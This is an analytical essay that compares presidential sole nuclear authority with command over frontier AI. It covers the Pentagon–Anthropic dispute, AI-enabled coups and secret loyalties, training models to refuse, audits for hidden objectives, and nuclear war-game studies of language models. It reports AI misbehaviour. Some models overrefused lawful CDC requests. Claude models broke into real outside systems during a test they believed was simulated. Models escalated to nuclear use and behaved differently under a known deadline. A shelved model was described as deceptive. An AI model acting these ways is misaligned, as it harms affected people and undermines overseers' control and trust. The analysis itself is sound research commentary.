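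Neither man had to defy a leader, either. Petrov doubted a machine's warning, and Arkhipov, if Orlov is right, helped to calm an exhausted colleague. Telling an insistent president that a nuclear order is illegal would be much harder, so these cases are only indirect evidence that an officer would do it.

### Should anyone else have to agree?

The usual argument for sole authority is speed. If enemy missiles are in the air, the president may have only minutes to respond before they destroy American land-based missiles. This is a serious argument when it comes to retaliation, though Perry and others reply that submarines would survive to strike back, so the president could wait until the attack was certain. The argument is weak for a first strike, because no incoming missiles limit the time to decide. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* that reformers now concentrate on preventing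 an unwise first strike, whereas earlier reforms aimed to stop unauthorised launches.

Defenders also say a second decision-maker would weaken deterrence. An enemy might try to kill or isolate that person, or hope that the two would disagree. Wellerstein suggests letting the system revert to one decision-maker in circumstances defined in advance, such as when nobody can reach the second. An enemy would then gain nothing by attacking the second person.

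The argument from civilian control is that elected politicians, not generals, should decide whether to launch a nuclear strike. Wellerstein agrees, but points out that two civilians could decide together. He adds that the present system arguably weakens civilian control, because people who call it safe are counting on military officers to refuse a bad order. If they want somebody to have a veto, he suggests, the rules should include one.

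Wellerstein is less certain about how many people should share the decision. Two or three may fall into groupthink, in which nobody challenges a shared assumption. In a larger group, each member may feel less responsible for the result, and the group may never agree. He wants nuclear planners to rely more on research into how groups behave.

H.R. 669, a bill that Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced in January 2025, would require a president to get Congress's approval before using nuclear weapons first. The president could still retaliate against a nuclear attack without that approval. Singh records that an earlier version had 81 co-sponsors in the House, all but one of them Democrats, and never came to a vote.

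The bill would bar a president from starting a nuclear war alone. But Congress is slow and divided, and an open debate about a nuclear strike might tempt the other side to attack first. Wellerstein suspects that the bill's supporters do not expect Congress ever to approve a first strike, which would in effect make the bill a ban on first use. Singh objects that such a law would make some useful threats impossible. Before the Gulf War of 1991, for example, American officials hinted that they might answer Iraqi chemical or biological weapons with nuclear ones, though they had privately ruled this out.

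The bill would also not prevent a reckless response to a nuclear attack. Wellerstein imagines a small hostile state firing one missile that breaks up in mid-air, or terrorists exploding a single bomb. In either case, the president could retaliate on any scale without asking anybody.

Other, more practical proposals would add one or two people to the decision. In 2025 a group of Nobel laureates urged nuclear states to adopt a two-person rule, like the one that already applies to the crews. Choosing the second person is difficult. A bill that Representative Scott Peters introduced in May 2025 would have the defence secretary certify to Congress that an order for a first strike was valid and legal. The national security experts Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would have the defence secretary confirm that the order is genuine and the attorney general confirm that it is legal, except during an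 enemy attack. Singh favours a similar scheme because it would spare military officers from judging whether an order is legal.

But the president chooses both of those officials and can dismiss them. For example, a second person who would reject nine out of ten unwise orders would cut the risk of an unwise strike by 90 per cent, while a loyalist picked by the president who would reject only one in ten would cut it by just 10 per cent. Three members of the Union of Concerned Scientists would instead require the consent of the two officials next in line for the presidency, usually the vice president and the House Speaker. The president can't dismiss either of them, and the Speaker may belong to the other party.

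A second veto would also sometimes block a justified strike. That risk seems worth accepting for a first strike, because there is usually time to reconsider after a mistaken refusal but not after a mistaken launch. The benefits and risks are more evenly balanced for retaliation, which is a reason to limit the rule to first use.

The constitutional objections are harder to dismiss. The president is commander-in-chief, and the Federation of American Scientists doubts the courts would accept a law giving an unelected official a veto over the use of force. Singh thinks Congress can decide which weapons the country owns but probably can't direct how the president uses them in a war. Wellerstein thinks the question is much more open, because the constitution divides power over war between the president and Congress, and no law gives the president sole authority over nuclear weapons.

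These objections are strongest in wartime, when an erratic president is also most dangerous. A legal duty to refuse unlawful orders gives little protection then, because a president can argue that almost any strike is necessary. A second person with a real veto could block a strike for being unwise, even if it was lawful.

Perry and the policy analyst Tom Collina would instead address the time pressure by taking land-based missiles off alert and ending the option to launch before an attack has landed. This would prevent a president from starting a war because of a false alarm. Weaver replies that the missiles' guidance systems often fail when crews switch them back on, and that in a crisis both sides might race to put their missiles back on alert. The proposal would also do little to stop a president from deliberately ordering a first strike from a submarine.

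The Federation of American Scientists concludes that sole authority may be the best system available as long as nuclear weapons exist, and that only abolishing them would remove the danger. That seems too pessimistic, because Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *Pressing the Button*, found no evidence that adversaries see states that decide collectively as less credible. Former energy secretary Ernest Moniz and former senator Sam Nunn also want more deliberation before a president decides, according to NTI, a nuclear security organisation.

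Lewis and Tertrais propose a smaller change that might survive a constitutional challenge. Congress would require the president, if time allowed, to consult at least the vice president, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs before using nuclear weapons. None of them would have a veto, so the president could still order the strike, but the officers at the command centre would have a clear reason to stop and ask questions if no consultation had taken place.

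## Who commands a frontier AI model, and does the fear of an unstable leader apply?

The head of a frontier AI company can usually decide when to release a model, though directors, employees, customers and governments have some power to interfere. AI models have no equivalent of a nuclear launch order, a single command that can cause the greatest harm the weapons are capable of. The fear of an unstable leader becomes more serious if AI can do the work of the soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse to obey.

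Gibbons compares the American president's sole authority over nuclear weapons with the positions of Sam Altman at OpenAI and Dario Amodei at Anthropic. Neither executive can kill millions of people within an hour, but each makes decisions that could eventually harm as many. She thinks the comparison usefully draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. Polls suggest that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority.

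The comparison to a president fits the stakes of Altman and Amodei's decisions better than it fits their job security. Removing a president takes Congress or the cabinet, while a board of directors can dismiss either man at any time. At Anthropic, a trust whose members own no shares in the company has the right to choose most of the directors. Mark Zuckerberg is more like a president, because he controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta and could replace any directors who turned against him.

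### Which decisions matter

Command over AI is also divided among several decisions, and different people can take or block each one.

| Decision | Who normally takes it | Who can block it | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model | Company leaders | Directors, investors and the cloud companies that supply the chips | Yes, the company can delete the weights |
| Use it inside the company | Company leaders | Directors and staff, if they know about it | The company can stop, but can't undo what the model has already done |
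| Offer it to customers | The chief executive, usually with advice from safety staff | Directors and governments | Yes, while the company runs the servers |
| Publish the weights | Company leaders | Directors and governments, but only beforehand | No |
| Set its rules | The company, through training and terms of use | Customers, by buying elsewhere, and anyone who has the weights, by retraining the model | Yes, with a new contract or a new version |
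| Switch it off | Whoever runs the servers | A court, if a government gave the order | Yes |

None of these decisions is equivalent to using a nuclear weapon. If a company releases a model and a customer later makes it attack a hospital's computers, the customer has used it as a weapon. A drunk company head could release a model on impulse, but the release would not itself destroy a city, and colleagues may be able to withdraw the model the next day. Publishing the weights is more like launching a land-based missile, because neither can be recalled.

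The delay also weakens the main argument for leaving the decision to one person, which is speed. An AI company tests a model for weeks before releasing it, so it has time to get a second signature. A company that waits may lose customers to a rival, but that is a much weaker reason for haste than an incoming nuclear attack. So the case for requiring a second person's consent is stronger for releasing a model than for nuclear retaliation, and strongest for publishing weights.

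Internal use is harder to check than a public release, because outsiders often don't know that a model exists until the company announces it. Before then, the company's leaders can use the model for research, software or business strategy, and only the staff can object.

### How checks on company heads have worked

OpenAI's board tried to remove Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. A non-profit controlled the company at the time, and its directors were supposed to put humanity's interests ahead of profit. They had the legal power to dismiss him, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

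The employees could force the board to give way because the company was worth little without them. They used that power to protect their chief executive, Sam Altman. Many had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the board had given them almost no explanation for firing him. A law firm later concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how staff would treat a chief executive they thought dangerous, but it shows that a board may be unable to use its legal powers against a popular one.

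A different check worked in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

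This is good evidence that safety staff can stop a commercially important release when the company's leaders listen to them. No one yet knows what would happen if a chief executive overruled them. The company also keeps any model it shelves.

*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, published by Axios in November 2026, reports that many employees no longer think the two companies can safely release their strongest models. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and have struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would keep the models away from malicious customers, but would leave the most capable AI with a few people whom hardly anyone outside the companies can observe. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make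 it safe.

The US government has tried to arrange some outside scrutiny of AI companies. On 29 September 2026, companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). In December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so some auditors may start before anyone has settled what they should check.

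Auditors could still help by giving a board another source of information. OpenAI's directors complained in 2023 that they were not getting the truth from their chief executive. But because the accord is voluntary, a company head who ignored an auditor's warning would risk bad publicity and trouble with Washington rather than a legal penalty. Like the proposal that a president should have to consult senior officials before a nuclear strike, the arrangement gives other people a reason to object but no power to stop the decision.

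### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Customers can also challenge a company's control over its model. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has done so most forcefully. The fullest account of the dispute is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. The terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine chooses and attacks targets without a human decision. At first, the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to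 $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to fight without human supervision, and that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it could not accept Anthropic's terms.

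Two incidents made officials more suspicious. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and an Anthropic official later discussed Claude's part in the operation with Palantir, a military contractor. A Palantir executive took this as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied objecting, and Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Still, a general could reasonably dislike needing a company's permission during a war.

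Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department, and gave it three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of sensitive military systems. Although that label would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security, he also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to compel the company to provide Claude without limits.

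Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that evening.

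The state's argument is that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Palmer Luckey, founder of the arms company Anduril, made this argument in a post quoted in *Anthropic and Alignment*, a March 2026 Stratechery article by the technology analyst Ben Thompson. Luckey pointed out that words such as "autonomous" and "defensive" are unclear in practice. He argued that whoever interprets them in a contract could end up making military policy, and that in a democracy elected leaders should make it.

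Anthropic replied that it did not want to run the military. Amodei publicly accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and said the company had never tried to limit the use of its technology case by case. A manufacturer can reasonably refuse to sell a product for uses it thinks the product can't handle safely. Luckey's argument also assumes that the law adequately limits what elected leaders may do, and Anthropic doubted that it did so for surveillance.

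The evidence in court suggested that Anthropic had much less control than either side's public statements implied. Its limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude existed only in the contract. It could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a copy it had delivered. To change Claude's behaviour, it would have to train a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers would test before using. In June, by contrast, Anthropic was able to switch off Fable for every customer worldwide because it controlled access to the servers. Whoever runs a model therefore has most of the day-to-day command over it, while its developer influences the next version.

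Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, which reached different results under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The law in that case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a military system, and Lin found no sign that Anthropic was one. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here". Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier, but did not agree that it could impose such broad penalties on one it had rejected.

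In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend a separate designation, made under a broader 2018 law, while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges did not want to manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

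On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority read the law to cover anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its use, even someone with noble intentions, which they accepted Anthropic might have. When Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch", the judges answered that it shaped Claude's behaviour each time it trained a new version, and that the military couldn't keep using old versions forever.

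Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deceptive acts such as sabotage, not a supplier openly enforcing its contract. She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet agreed when he wrote on 20 November, so the September ruling still stood.

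Neither court decided whether a government should be able to use AI for anything lawful. The Pentagon was always free to reject Anthropic's terms and buy elsewhere, and it did. A supplier's contract is a weak check on a reckless leader, because a government with several suppliers can choose the one with the fewest objections. The designation also gives other companies a strong reason not to voice their doubts. But Anthropic's refusal made the argument public, which an officer's private misgivings might never have done.

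### Can private control last?

Some writers see the quarrel as an early sign that governments will not leave AI to private companies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted this in 2024 in "The Project", chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*. He expected scientists, executives and officials to gradually agree that superintelligence was close. A frightening demonstration, such as an AI that helped novices make biological weapons or hacked critical systems on its own, would then persuade the government that AI was a decisive military technology. He expected the government to take charge by about 2027 or 2028, perhaps through contracts like those it has with aircraft manufacturers. Aschenbrenner thought it absurd to expect a start-up to keep control of such a weapon, and preferred a military chain of command under constitutional checks to the private judgement of a chief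 executive.

Thompson's argument does not depend on democracy being better. In *Anthropic and Alignment*, he notes that Amodei himself compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson argues that if AI is that powerful, a company that decides how its models may be used is building a power base that could eventually rival the American military, and no state that can prevent this will tolerate it. He concludes that either Anthropic accepts a subordinate position, in which Congress and the president decide, or the government destroys the company or removes Amodei.

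Three months later the government ordered Anthropic to restrict access to Fable and Mythos. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Thompson (2026) was not surprised. He thought critics who said Mythos was too weak to justify the order were missing the point, because if this model was not powerful enough, a later one would be.

The forum post *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* accepts that AI may advance very quickly but disputes that governments must take it over. Electricity and computing have enormous military value, yet stayed largely in private hands. A government can keep a military advantage, and its secrets, by controlling the last steps of production instead of the whole industry.

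The events of 2026 partly support both views. Thompson was right that the government would assert itself, but it did so with a letter and a procurement rule, without owning any part of Anthropic. A state may see little reason to nationalise a company if it can switch off the company's best model within hours.

Greater state control would not necessarily make AI safer from an unstable leader. In the United States, it could give the same person power over both nuclear weapons and the most capable AI. Thompson wants Congress involved, but Congress has no part in an American decision to launch nuclear weapons, and the executive acted alone in the orders against Anthropic. Amodei is also uneasy about private companies controlling AI. Bolt (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies*, reports that he suggested some form of joint governance instead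 of control by the government alone. Joint governance seems the better aim, though it will be hard to design an arrangement in which each side can stop the other in practice.

### A leader who needs fewer people

Every ruler so far has needed other people to carry out orders. A ruler can't arrest the opposition if the police refuse. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Officers could also refuse an order to launch nuclear weapons, but a strike takes far fewer people than governing a country.

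Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a small group might seize or keep power without persuading many others to help. A head of state, a group of officers or the leaders of an AI company could do this.

They describe how this could happen. A head of state could insist that military and government AI obey him personally, as some rulers demand personal loyalty from their guards. This might not require a fully automated army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way. Or someone inside an AI company could train a secret loyalty into its models. Armies and ministries would then buy systems that appeared to serve them but would help the plotter at the right moment. If those models helped build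 their successors, they might pass the loyalty on.

The remaining route is exclusive access. A few people at a leading company could have a model much better than anyone else's at hacking, persuasion, military planning and weapons design, and run a huge number of copies of it. Human experts would be much harder to recruit in such numbers, and some of them would tell outsiders what was happening.

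A simple calculation shows why replacing people matters. Suppose a plot needs the help of *k* people, and each has an independent chance *q* of refusing and exposing it. The chance that nobody does so is

(1 − *q*)^*k*.

If *q* is 5 per cent, a plot that needs a hundred people has about a 0.6 per cent chance of getting through. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only five people, the chance is about 77 per cent.

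Using many AI systems would not by itself restore the lost protection. A hundred copies of one model have the same training, so they would tend to obey or refuse together. A plotter who runs the model in private can also reword a request until the model complies, whereas one badly judged approach to a human officer could end in arrest.

This is a more serious version of the unstable-leader worry than an irresponsible release, although instability is only part of it. A coup takes patience and planning, so an ambitious, clear-headed leader may be more dangerous than an erratic one. An erratic leader already in office could benefit more simply, because there would no longer be staff to delay or ignore a wild order.

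Today's AI cannot replace an army or most of a government. Robots are still limited, and people guard the buildings and run the power stations. Rivals also give some protection, because the leading companies' models are close in ability, and a plotter with an excellent model would probably face opponents with models nearly as good. This is one of the better arguments for having several holders of AI. But rivals give less protection inside a country if its government buys from a single supplier, or if a company uses a model internally for months before anyone else has one as good. The unreleased models that Axios describes already give a few people access to abilities that the public doesn't have.

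### Refusal built into the model

If AI is going to replace soldiers and officials, one response is to train it to refuse some of the orders they might have refused. Anthropic tries to do this with Claude's constitution, which it published in January 2026 and uses in training. The constitution describes the character and behaviour the company wants Claude to have, and says that illegitimate seizures of power have needed "many human hands". Anthropic wants Claude, as one of those hands, to refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

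Claude is supposed to consider whether someone is gaining power through a process widely accepted as fair, such as an election, or through fraud and coercion. It should also consider whether courts, the press or voters could still hold that person to account, and whether the plan depends on secrecy. Anthropic lists helping with the most extreme and clearly illegitimate seizures of power among the few things Claude must never do, whatever the argument.

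This safeguard is limited because the company that trains a refusal into a model can also train it out. A chief executive who wanted help with a coup would have loyal staff make another version of Claude rather than ask the public one. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models and says that some specialised models may not fully fit it. Other developers may write weaker rules, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals.

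Governments may also resist buying such a model. The Washington appeals court held that a supplier can be a security risk if it might shape a product to deny its use, even for good reasons. A military model that Anthropic had trained to refuse certain orders would seem to fit that description fairly well. The ruling did not address this case, but a company that wanted to sell AI to the Pentagon would have reason to worry.

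A model may also be unable to tell when it should refuse, because, like a missile officer in a bunker, it often has only the information other people choose to give it. A plotter could describe a real operation as an exercise or divide the work into tasks that look harmless. In a disputed election, two people might each claim to be the lawful president and ask for help against the other's "coup". A human official could call colleagues or go and see what was happening, but the plotter may control all the information the model receives.

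As in the always/never dilemma, the opposite mistake, refusing a lawful order, is also dangerous. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Those refusals were a nuisance, but if every copy of a military model refused a lawful order during an invasion, the result could be a disaster, and no second group of soldiers would be standing by to carry out the order.

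A model that went further and acted against lawful leaders would be worse, because its developers would in effect have given it, or themselves, a veto over an elected government. Hegseth's complaint about a private veto was exaggerated in Anthropic's case, but it would be justified against a model that locked a general out of his own systems because it disapproved of a war.

Anthropic tries to avoid this by asking Claude to behave like a conscientious objector. Claude may openly decline to take part, but it should not lie, sabotage the work or resist being shut down or retrained. A government that Claude mistakenly refuses can therefore use people or another system instead, but so can a usurper who controls the servers.

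That seems the right compromise while nobody can be sure of a model's judgement, but it works only if the person giving orders can't also change the training. Davidson and his co-authors want rules that stop AI from helping with coups, outside checks for hidden loyalties, and shared control over the most powerful systems. A military could, for example, require several independent officials to agree before anyone altered its models' rules. This would apply the two-person rule for missile crews to the people who train the AI.

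Outsiders would also need a way to check that nobody had broken the rule. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams that could examine the weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only question the model as an ordinary customer would, failed. Finding a loyalty that a capable plotter had tried hard to hide would presumably be more difficult. The auditors companies are now hiring will have little chance of finding one unless the companies give them access to the weights and training data.

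## Can an AI system itself be the unstable decision-maker?

An AI system can make erratic and harmful decisions, and several did so on real computer systems in 2026. Unlike a warhead, an AI agent chooses its own steps towards a goal, so the person who gave the order may not know what the agent will do. The trouble in the cases described here came from models that kept working on an assigned task when a sensible person would have stopped, or that changed their choices because of wording, time pressure or what other agents had done. No agent in these cases showed aims of its own.

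Nobody can diagnose a model's moods, so "unstable" has to describe its behavior. A model might give different answers to the same question, or escalate a conflict when it is losing. It might pursue a task beyond the limits its users set, or act differently when a situation looks like a test. A model that seems steady in one of these respects may be unreliable in another.

### Different answers to the same question

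The simplest check of a model's stability is to ask it the same question several times. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, varied the countries in them, and asked eight models each resulting question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the model advised a nuclear-armed state and could recommend either no escalation or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force.

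All five answers matched on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. Many of the differences were modest, such as threatening conventional force in one answer and using it in another. But on 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and neither in others. This happened on 13 per cent of questions for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 42 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2.

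Some of this variation is deliberate. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers, and a lower setting makes them more repeatable. But a repeatable answer can still be a bad one. Gemini was the most consistent model on crisis questions and also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers. Jensen and colleagues did not put the same questions to human experts, so it is unclear whether generals would have been more consistent.

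Changes that should be irrelevant can have a larger effect. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the last move in a game between two imaginary countries. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons, and the other side could not retaliate. In a version where the model's side was certain to win without a nuclear strike, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched one in 40 per cent of runs when prompted in English and in none when prompted in Japanese.

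The language of the model's reasoning mattered more than the language of the question. With the prompt in English, Claude launched in 93 per cent of runs when Touchent told it to reason in English, and in 37 per cent when he told it to reason in Japanese. Its Japanese reasoning often mentioned lives or moral costs, which were not in the prompt. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about the bomb dwells more on its victims. But reasoning in Japanese is not a general safeguard, because five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

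### Nuclear crises as games

Researchers have also let models play out whole crises. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early and influential test. In each run, copies of one model controlled eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days. Each nation could choose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three opening situations and ran each combination ten times.

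All five models escalated at first, often suddenly and unpredictably. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. In the scenario that began peacefully, about 0.2 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions were nuclear attacks, which came to more than one attack per run on average because each run included so many actions.

The worst results came from GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. About 7 per cent of its actions were nuclear. When explaining one attack, it wrote that many countries had nuclear weapons and added, "We have it! Let's use it." All these models are now obsolete, and Rivera and colleagues presented the work as a proof of concept.

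In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) partly repeated the experiment and found that such behaviour can easily change. They ran the peaceful opening with a small open-weight model from Mistral. Adding fewer than 50 words telling the model to consider de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear attacks. Lowering the temperature almost to zero cut the score by 48 per cent.

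Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to keep language models out of national security work are premature. Their evidence comes from one model, with ten runs per setting. It is also worrying, because someone could probably make an AI adviser more warlike as easily as less warlike.

Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026) is the study behind the headlines about "bloodthirsty" AI. It pitted OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against one another, and against copies of themselves, in 21 games. Each model led one of two nuclear superpowers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announced intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each nuclear action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally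 becoming more extreme than the model had chosen.

Payne reports that models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* puts this at 20 games out of 21. King's College London, where Payne works, instead announced that models had threatened nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of scenarios. Both sides made nuclear signals in the same share of games, which makes the two claims easier to confuse.

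Even the figure for use may be a little too high, because Payne seems to count every action from tactical use upwards, and some of the higher steps are only threats, such as a warning of a strategic strike. By this count, Claude reached tactical use or a higher step in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent.

All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme and the accident rule turned it into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight possible concessions, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time in response to nuclear threats and strikes.

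The models had to write down their reasons, which were mostly about reputation and bargaining. Claude wrote that limited nuclear use would show that "conventional defeat will not be accepted passively". GPT-5.2 described one set of nuclear strikes as "strictly limited to military targets". Gemini threatened the enemy's cities and wrote, "we either win together or perish together." Payne notes in *Shall we play a game?* (2026) that the models treated attacking cities as a special step, but the first use of a nuclear weapon as just another stage of the conflict.

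The most worrying result for anyone who tests models is that GPT-5.2 behaved differently when it knew a game would end on a certain turn. In games without a deadline, it was usually restrained and lost every game against the other two models, so a tester who had seen only those games would have called it cautious. In games with a known deadline, it crossed the nuclear line every time and won three-quarters of its games.

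### How much the games prove

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to treating these games as a guide to real nuclear crises. War games with human players show how people reason under pressure, while games between language models provide evidence only about the models. The escalation does not surprise Panda and Reddie, because most published writing on nuclear strategy is about threats and resolve. Governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use the weapons, and their private doubts rarely appear in training data.

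Payne's rules also favoured escalation. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to how much more aggressive it was, and a large enough gain won the game. The models received the results of this rule after each turn, but not the numbers behind it. Payne had also described one of the two leaders to them as unpredictable and tolerant of risk. A concession was usually a bad move under these conditions, so the lack of concessions is less puzzling than Payne finds it.

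A more practical objection is that the models were given a role they will never have. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no political leader would hand over the most important decision of their life to a machine. Payne agrees that "No one's handing nuclear codes to ChatGPT", but thinks the results matter because models will increasingly advise the people who decide.

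Later tests used different set-ups from Payne's tournament, and at first appear to contradict its results. In the much larger study by Jensen and colleagues, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers to crisis questions, though the models recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

Part of the difference comes from counting games instead of answers. Payne's games lasted almost 16 turns on average, and two models acted on each turn, so each game had about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47 per cent of games would include at least one. For 95 per cent of games to include one, the chance per decision would have to be about 9 per cent. The decisions were not independent, because one strike tends to provoke another. Even so, the models probably chose nuclear use several times as often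 in Payne's games as in the questions from Jensen and colleagues, and the design of the games is the most likely reason.

One model, GPT-5.2, took part in all three of the 2026 studies.

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a nuclear-armed state in a single crisis question | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Win a long crisis against another nuclear power | 17% of games |
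| Payne, with a deadline | The same, but with a known last turn | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Make the last move in a game against a side that cannot retaliate | 93–100% of runs, depending on the scenario and language |

GPT-5.2's choices depended on its task and on what counted as winning, so it makes little sense to ask how warlike it is in general. Human leaders respond to circumstances too, but a government that buys a model can't assume that good behaviour in one kind of test will carry over to a different job.

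A model's response also depends on whether it treats the task as a game. Touchent found that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when he asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but agreed to play when he presented the same choice as a board game. Agreeing to play is reasonable as long as no real launch decision depends on the answer.

### Real targets in a supposed simulation

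In 2026, several models attacked real targets in exercises they had been told were simulations. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August and published a detailed assessment in September.

All four happened during hacking tests that an outside company had built. Each model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. According to the instructions, it had no internet access, but a mistake in the test setup gave it access. Anthropic ran the models without the safeguards against hacking that it puts on its public versions.

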